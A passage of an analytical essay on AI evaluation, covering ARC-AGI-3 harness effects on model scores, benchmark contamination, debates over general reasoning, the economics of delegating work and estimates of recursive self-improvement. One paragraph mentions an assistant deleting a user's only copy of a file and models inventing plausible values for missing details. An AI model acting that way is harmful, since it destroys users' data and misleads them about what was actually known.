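ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra kept similar notes in its own shorthand. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Other notes list the rules or the next few moves. With notes like these, a model can keep a theory of how the game works and correct it, which GPT-5.5 rarely managed.

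### What the second harness does

OpenAI had already argued in July that the standard harness was holding its models back. By its account, a turn in that harness works like this:

1. The model receives the new screen and a record of earlier screens, moves and notes.
2. It reasons privately, then replies with a move and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness adds the reply to the record but discards the private reasoning.
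4. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part.

A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record holds at most about 42 screens. By its sixtieth move, a model no longer has access to the start of the game.

The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, changes the last two steps. OpenAI's system keeps the private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and returns it to the model on the next turn. When the conversation gets too long, the system replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. Neither change gives the model any information about the games.

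OpenAI tried both settings with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of a game that OpenAI shows on video, although no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. Some of the errors from the spring may therefore have come from the harness, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move might well remain unsure whether it is playing Tetris or Pong.

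In September, ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
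| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the bottom row, the score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent even with reasoning set to "none", when there should have been little or no private reasoning to keep. So for Astra, the way the harness handled the visible record may have mattered more than the retained reasoning. Running the model with only one of the two settings switched on would test this.

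### Model or software

Several news reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two figures come from different harnesses. The Next Web had made the same comparison, and corrects it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison uses the standard harness, where Astra scores 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8 per cent. The Next Web argues that an assembled system achieved the 99.9 per cent, whereas the product on sale is a model.

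Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* goes further and calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. The Next Web points out that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI's customers can switch the features on, but another company can't run its own model through OpenAI's system.

However, rivals can build comparable harnesses. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents, an open-source project, claims that the same model scored 99.95 per cent in the project's harness. If these results hold up, the standard scores also understated what Anthropic's model could do.

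ARC Prize originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who had prepared it for the test. Results from a harness built by researchers at Duke University were good evidence for this policy. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored zero with or without it. The researchers had developed the harness on a few public games, and its benefits didn't carry over to every new one.

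That evidence counts against harnesses tailored to particular games, but much less against the Provider Adapter, which contains no game-specific strategy and raised Astra's score on games that ARC Prize had not published. The human testers also remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next. On the other hand, the standard harness is the same for every company's model, which was ARC Prize's defense of it in July, according to The Decoder. It also tests the useful skill of choosing what to write down.

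The 99.9 per cent score is therefore the better measure of what Astra can do with OpenAI's usual settings, and the 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing it with other companies' models. The settings alone don't produce a near-perfect score, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with the same two settings, on public games that are easier than the private ones.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might one day see Astra as the model with which artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It calls Astra meaningful progress but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

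### What the rise leaves open

Astra's results are strong evidence that a language model can discover an unstated goal in an unfamiliar game and plan towards it. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Neither random moves nor a plan repeated from a familiar game can produce this result. ARC Prize had expected that even after models could finish the games, they would need much more exploration than people.

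The games are also closer than the PDDL tasks to the unpublished domains that could test Kambhampati's claim about approximate retrieval, because ARC Prize kept their rules secret. But the format has been public since a preview in July 2025, so a developer could have trained a model on thousands of invented games of the same kind. Astra might then have learned much about what such games tend to require, and its score would show transfer to new games of a type it had practised.

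ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. Those tests encode colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned them. Outsiders can't tell how much similar practice Astra had. Every test on the semi-private games also sends them to a developer's system, which creates a small risk that they leak into later training.

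Experience with the same games can greatly improve a model's score. Agno, which sells software for building agents, reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37 per cent on its own and 96 per cent after receiving lessons that GPT-5.6 had learned from playing. Agno ran this test itself, but the result shows why a high score is hard to interpret without knowing what the model had seen before.

Astra was also expensive, at about $342 per game for its 99.9 per cent run, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Higher spending doesn't explain the differences between Astra's scores, since its best result in the standard harness was also its cheapest there. But the models weren't compared on equal budgets. In the same harness, GPT-5.5's whole run cost about $10,000 and Astra's cost $26,000.

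A fair retest would use new games in a different format, made after the models' training ended, and would run each model several times. It should include GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, with the current prompt and the same spending limit as Astra. Each model would play both in the standard harness and with its own company's memory features. New human players should play the same games, and the results should include those who gave up.

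Even then, a single score would reflect both how well a model discovers the goal and how well it does everything else the game requires. ARC Prize could separate these by running each game in two more versions, one that states the goal and one that states both the goal and the rules. If a model did much better at cd82 once it was told to copy the picture, its main difficulty was discovering the goal. If it needed the rules as well, it had trouble learning how the game worked. If it still failed with both, it couldn't plan or carry out the solution.

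## What the failures show about general capability

People draw three conclusions from these failures that go further than the evidence. Some take a simple mistake as proof that language models can't reason generally. Some suspect that a single weakness causes lost plans, missed conditions and unused knowledge. Others expect the failures to disappear soon because so many already have.

"General capability" can mean breadth, which is how many kinds of task a model does well. It can also mean learning new tasks as efficiently as a person does, which is how ARC Prize defines AGI, or completing whole projects unsupervised. A model that answers questions well in tax, chemistry and law has breadth even if it fails at an unfamiliar game, and a model that learns quickly may still need someone to check its work. Poor unprompted transfer is mainly a weakness in learning, and losing track of plans or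 overlooking conditions mainly limits unsupervised work.

### From a simple mistake to a missing ability

The argument from simple mistakes is strongest when the question is very easy. A general method of reasoning doesn't depend on the subject, so someone who can work out what a delivery requires should also be able to work out what a car wash requires. If a model solves hard problems but gives an answer that leaves the car at home, it presumably solved the hard ones another way, perhaps by drawing on similar problems in its training. Marcus makes the same argument about his small networks, which returned even numbers correctly but had never learned the rule.

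The argument depends on the assumption that a system with an ability will always use it, but two models had more ability than their first results showed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually corrected its car-wash answer when Jo asked how the car would get washed. GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning set to "none", nearly tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score in the second harness.

People also fail at simple reasoning. In the Wason selection task, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, often by choosing E and 4.

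A reader's comment on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, a 2024 forum post, uses this task to argue that such experiments would make us doubt that people can reason generally. Psychologists were looking for questions that people would get wrong, and the participants had little reason to think past their first answer. Much the same is true of many tests of language models, at least when the model can't write out its reasoning.

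One mistake is some evidence that a system lacks general reasoning, but not proof. In Opper's survey, 28.5 per cent of people gave the wrong answer to the car-wash question. If a system without general reasoning would get it wrong 80 per cent of the time, a wrong answer is 0.80 / 0.285 ≈ 2.8 times as likely from such a system as from a person. Someone who previously thought it as likely as not that the system lacks general reasoning should now be about 74 per cent confident that it does. Failing ten more questions about short distances would add less evidence than it seems to, because a single bias towards walking could explain every failure.

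People make such mistakes too, so a model that makes them could still be a general reasoner, but the comparison doesn't establish that it is one. In the comments on the 2024 post, its writer suggests that general reasoning includes working step by step with almost no errors in any subject. The commenter replies that people make many errors and get by because they can often tell when they are right. If the commenter is right, general reasoning comes in degrees, and a simple mistake is better evidence of unreliability than of a missing ability.

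A failure is much stronger evidence if it persists across several wordings, with a hint and with plenty of room to reason. The word-endings test by Yang and colleagues comes close to this standard, because their model still failed after they suppressed its tendency to copy. But that model was small, and few reported failures of frontier models have been tested in all these ways.

### One cause or several

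If these failures have a single cause, one remedy might fix them all. The most natural candidate is that a model's next words depend more on the nearby text than on the goal of the task. Such a model might drift during a long plan, answer the question about distance instead of the one about the car, and fail to retrieve a lesson that would help.

If this were right, a model should do badly on every test that requires it to keep track of a distant goal or infer an unstated one. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on four tests from earlier sections.

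| What the model had to do | Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find plans for stated goals | Tasks solved out of 360 | 245 | Best classical planner: 234 |
| Respond to hidden constraints | Selectivity | 0.826 | Human raters: 0.867 |
| Plan for a goal that is only implied | Score out of 100 | 59.9 | People: 61.1 |
| Work out and reach the goal of an unfamiliar game | ARC-AGI-3 score, March 2026 | 0.37% | Average tester: about 48% on the public games |

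Gemini matched or nearly matched the comparison on the first three tests but failed almost completely on the fourth. A general difficulty in keeping track of goals doesn't easily explain this pattern. Trouble with exploration or memory is a more likely explanation, because the games also require a player to learn the controls by trying them and to remember what happened many screens ago.

DeepSeek R1's results distinguish planning from handling hidden constraints. Its selectivity was 0.843, slightly higher than Gemini's, yet it solved only 157 of the planning tasks. Some other failures have no obvious connection to goals. Models miscounted the squares in a corridor when the goal was in plain view, and they failed to name a celebrity when given the name of the celebrity's parent.

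This evidence counts against a single cause but doesn't rule one out. The tests differ greatly in difficulty, and a mild weakness might show up only in the hardest one. The table also lacks a figure for unprompted transfer, because none of the experiments described so far tested it cleanly on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What a correlation across models would show

A better study would give the same few dozen models a planning test, paired questions about hidden constraints and a test of unprompted transfer. If one weakness caused all three failures, models that did well on one test should do well on the others. No published study appears to have measured this.

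Scores on more ordinary benchmarks are highly correlated. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for tests in the same category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. However, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of writing code and a test of difficult general knowledge, though figures in that comparison can be based on as few as five models.

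High correlations are weak evidence of a common cause, because models released years apart differ on almost everything. Children's reading and running speeds also rise together, because older children are better at both. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect. His main analysis used scores on 12 benchmarks from 96 model configurations, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings. One factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the benchmarks' shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share fell by about 15 percentage points.

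So a strong common factor remains even after controlling for newness. But Zhu also found that using several factors instead of one gave slightly better predictions of a model's score on a held-out benchmark. This advantage reversed when he used a different family of prediction methods.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways a common factor could arise, both of which would make scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

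Epoch AI's data include two tests that resemble the tasks models fail at. SimpleBench consists of trick questions about everyday situations, and Balrog has models play games. Both have almost as much weight in the common factor as a test of graduate-level science, which gives the deep view some support. However, several Claude models were unusually good at acting as agents without being exceptional at advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic has chosen to work on.

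An experiment could test whether the three failures share a cause better than any correlation could. A harness could restate the goal before every step of a plan, every everyday request and every transfer problem. If the common cause is that models lose track of the goal, all three scores should rise. If only the planning score rose, the other two failures would need separate explanations.

### Whether the trend will close the gaps

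The case for expecting the failures to disappear rests on how quickly earlier evidence against general reasoning weakened. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* revisits three kinds of evidence that its writer had named in June 2024: block stacking, scheduling and the visual puzzles of the first ARC test. All three weakened within four months. OpenAI's o1-preview solved about half of the obfuscated block-stacking tasks and scored 21.2 per cent on the ARC puzzles, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o. The scheduling evidence weakened because a reader found many errors in the paper behind it.

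The writer had attached probabilities to several predictions and now revised them.

| Prediction | June 2024 | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving on block stacking and ARC as they grow | 75% | 100% (it had happened) |
| Models alone reach 85 per cent on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-5 or Claude 4, with simple software around it, reaches 85 per cent | 60% | 75% |
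| The current architecture, with tools, comes to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

Every revision was upwards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's later results on much larger block-stacking tasks support the change.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best model's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Seven weeks after her forecast, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours.

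In November, press accounts reported a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is at the top of her January range and well short of the 100 hours in her other guess. This second-hand figure doesn't settle which guess was better, but a forecaster who has just been too cautious can overcorrect.

A selection effect also shapes the record. Epoch AI suspects that a benchmark attracts attention when the top models do badly on it. Developers then have a reason to work on whatever it measures. A long list of solved benchmarks therefore shows that failures tend to shrink once researchers have turned them into tests, but it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has yet found a way to score.

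Progress has been slower where a program can't check the answer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 met fewer unstated needs on a simulated phone than GPT-5 did, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Cotra's forecast is likewise limited to well-defined software work. She thinks agents can already do some extremely well-specified jobs that would take a person more than 100 hours, such as writing a compiler.

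If we live in Epoch AI's contingent world, the remaining gaps will close only as fast as developers fund work on them. Models would then improve last at work that is hard to score, because developers need a measure of success to train on. In the deep world, progress on mathematics and code would carry over to this hard-to-score work.

### An uneven profile

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, describes how unevenly these abilities have developed, a pattern researchers call "jagged intelligence". Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only about half the time, compared with 90 per cent for people.

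The same chapter reports that agents' success on a set of ordinary computer tasks rose from roughly 12 to 66 per cent, within six percentage points of human performance. Robots succeeded at 89 per cent of simulated handling tasks but only 12 per cent of real household tasks. The tasks differ, and a robot can fail because of problems with gripping or vision. Still, the comparison fits the wider pattern that systems succeed sooner in predictable settings.

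Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, looked for patterns in the failures themselves. They reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks, listed more than sixty named types of error and merged them into six groups:

- wrong or invented tool calls
- plans that break constraints
- decline over long tasks
- poor coordination between agents
- unsafe responses to unclear or hostile instructions
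- faults in the tests

The most relevant finding is that a model that can do the parts of a task may still fail at the whole. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, GPT-4 often met individual constraints but produced a fully valid plan only 0.6 per cent of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10 per cent, and the best system with outside verifiers reached about 65 per cent.

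These figures are better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how common those failures are now. Albayaydh and colleagues mostly selected papers that analysed errors, so failures were bound to be prominent, and many of the models are old. For example, they report that frontier models succeed less than 10 per cent of the time on tasks that take people over four hours. In METR's 2026 measurements, the best models succeed half the time on tasks that take people well over four hours. Albayaydh and colleagues also acknowledge that another team might have drawn the six groups differently.

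### What to delegate

Because models' abilities are uneven, the length of a task is a poor guide to whether a model can be trusted with it. How easily someone can tell a good result from a bad one matters at least as much.

Let *H* be the cost of having a person do the job, *q* the chance that the agent succeeds, and *k* the cost of running the agent and checking its work. If the person does the job whenever the agent fails, an attempt costs *k* + (1 − *q*)*H* on average. Delegating is therefore worthwhile when

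*k* < *qH*.

OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At that rate, an eight-hour job is worth giving to an agent if running it and checking the result takes less than 2.8 hours of the person's time. A programmer with good automatic tests may need only minutes to check the result, but an accountant who has to go through all the client's records again to check a tax return saves no time.

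The formula assumes that the check catches every failure, but the failures it is most likely to miss are violations of unstated conditions. If an assistant is asked to delete a file and deletes the only copy, it has done what the request said, so a check against the request will pass. Albayaydh and colleagues also cite a study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing details instead of asking. Before delegating such work, it is more useful to list what must not happen than to describe the goal at greater length.

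Models score much lower on tax work when they have to find the problems themselves. The AI Index reports scores of 60 to 90 per cent on professional evaluations, including tax. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents must investigate a client's records and notice issues the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 per cent of attempts. The marking explains part of this, since a pass requires 95 per cent on the scoring rubric. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells training data to AI companies. But a high pass mark suits tax work, where one serious omission can harm the client even if the rest of the return is right.

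Cotra raises the possibility that long projects need no special ability. Most of them may consist of many shorter tasks, so agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might complete a project of any size by dividing it up. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. Whoever divides it has to write down the context that a human team would already share, and leaving out an important condition would mislead every agent.

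### Automating AI research

AI research is the most consequential work that a company might delegate to its models, because better models could then help build still better ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this feedback would keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing power. Their estimate has three parts:

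1. A gain of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by some proportion *g*.
2. More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues put this return at about 1, so 10 per cent more effort eventually makes algorithms about 10 per cent more efficient.
3. More efficient algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of computing power, or about 4.5 points per doubling.

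The acceleration sustains itself if one point of progress leads to more than one further point:

1 × *g* × 6.5 > 1, or *g* > 0.15.

Each point would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding agents had no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gain is a factor of 4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09, or 9 per cent per point. One point of progress then leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, so the feedback dies away.

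Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise. If the entire gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. In a METR note, two of the economists describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

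The failures matter here because they could become bottlenecks. Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing power for that process to zero, the total would fall only by half. Agents are most likely to speed up work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and several researchers it cites think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

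Choosing which idea deserves attention is harder to check, but models are improving at it too. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are needed for the feedback, so models could improve very quickly at code and mathematics while still missing what clients forgot to mention. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though it might later spread, for example if the models discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

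When METR asked forecasters in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He was predicting a different event, so the forecasts don't directly conflict.

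Better data would help more than further forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running models. They also want a randomised trial that measures how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity.

### Results that would change each view

The four views of what the failures mean predict different results in experiments that researchers could run now.

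| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural failure | Models fail in unpublished planning domains that classical planners handle easily | After training on puzzles of up to 30 swaps, a model solves puzzles that need 100 |
| A stage of training | Training only on mathematics and code also improves selectivity and the handling of unstated needs | Further generations of models improve only on work that a program can check |
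| Finding the problem | Adding the unstated goals and conditions to a brief removes most failures in real work | Agents fail about as often with a complete brief |
| Errors of measurement | Most failures vanish with ordinary requests, reasoning switched on and a good harness | Independent tests under those conditions find similar failure rates |

Some results would support two views at once. For example, even if a complete brief fixed most failures, the training view could still explain why models had become so good at everything the brief specified.

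The test with a complete brief is probably the easiest to run. A company that already records its agents' failures could take a hundred of them, ask the person who set each task what the instructions had left out, and rerun the same model on both the original and the completed instructions. It would need to rerun the original because some agents would succeed on a second attempt anyway.
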